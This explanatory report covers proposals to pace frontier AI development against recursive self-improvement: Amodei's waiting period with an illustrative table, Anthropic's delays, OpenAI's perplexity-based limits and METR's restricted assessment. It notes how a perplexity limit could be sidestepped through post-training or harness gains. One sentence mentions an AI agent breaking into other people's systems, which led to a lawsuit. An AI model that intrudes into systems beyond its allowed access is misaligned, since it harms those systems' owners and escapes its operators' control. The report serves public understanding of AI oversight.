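The waiting period is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose, for illustration, that the first successor takes 120 days to build and that each new model halves the time needed to build the next. Without a wait, later generations would take almost no time to build.

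| Wait before each new model can work on the next | Time for five generations | Time for ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 233 days | 240 days |
| 14 days | 289 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 473 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 593 days | 1,050 days |

The wait hardly matters when development is slow and matters most when it threatens to accelerate out of control. The real effect would be smaller than in this example, because older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

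Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. He described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

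OpenAI offered a different way to set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. He suggested that laboratories agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief scientist replied with a similar record for Anthropic's models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

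The measure, known as perplexity, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next words. If the probabilities for two words are 1/2 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely words. A lower number means better prediction. Kaplan explains that the measure doesn't reflect the second stage of training, when models learn to solve problems and write code. A laboratory could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its model much more capable. It could also improve the harness, which raised Astra's score by 37 points without changing the model.

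### Whether safety came before being first

By taking these steps, OpenAI gave up a planned release, and Anthropic delayed its next model although no rival had promised to do the same. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

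A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that either company put safety before being first. A laboratory with a three-month lead can delay for six weeks and still be ahead. A delay longer than the lead would be much stronger evidence that safety came first, but neither company has promised one. Both also had commercial reasons to be careful, because an agent that breaks into other people's systems is a faulty product. California sued OpenAI over one such incident in November.

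The timing weakens Anthropic's case too. The company paused new frontier releases only after releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, the month it also went public. Its share price rose 5% on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do the company much harm.

There is also some evidence that Anthropic had been speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company could stop work for six weeks of the year and still make 77% more progress than it had the year before. Amodei could reply that METR made its assessment in October, before the delay, and that he had promised only that progress would be slower than it otherwise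 would have been.

Other critics object to his plan itself. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He adds that rules written for companies with many lawyers would protect those companies from competition. Applying the rules only to frontier companies partly answers this, though a small company would eventually face them if it grew. Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint. He says Amodei asserts, but never argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

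In December, a limit on the speed of AI development was still only a proposal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill under revision in the House of Representatives that would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and were due to take control in January.

Until such a law exists, outsiders depend on what the companies let them see. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access for its October assessment, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster, which would be a sensible concern whether a company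 wanted to slow the race or win it.
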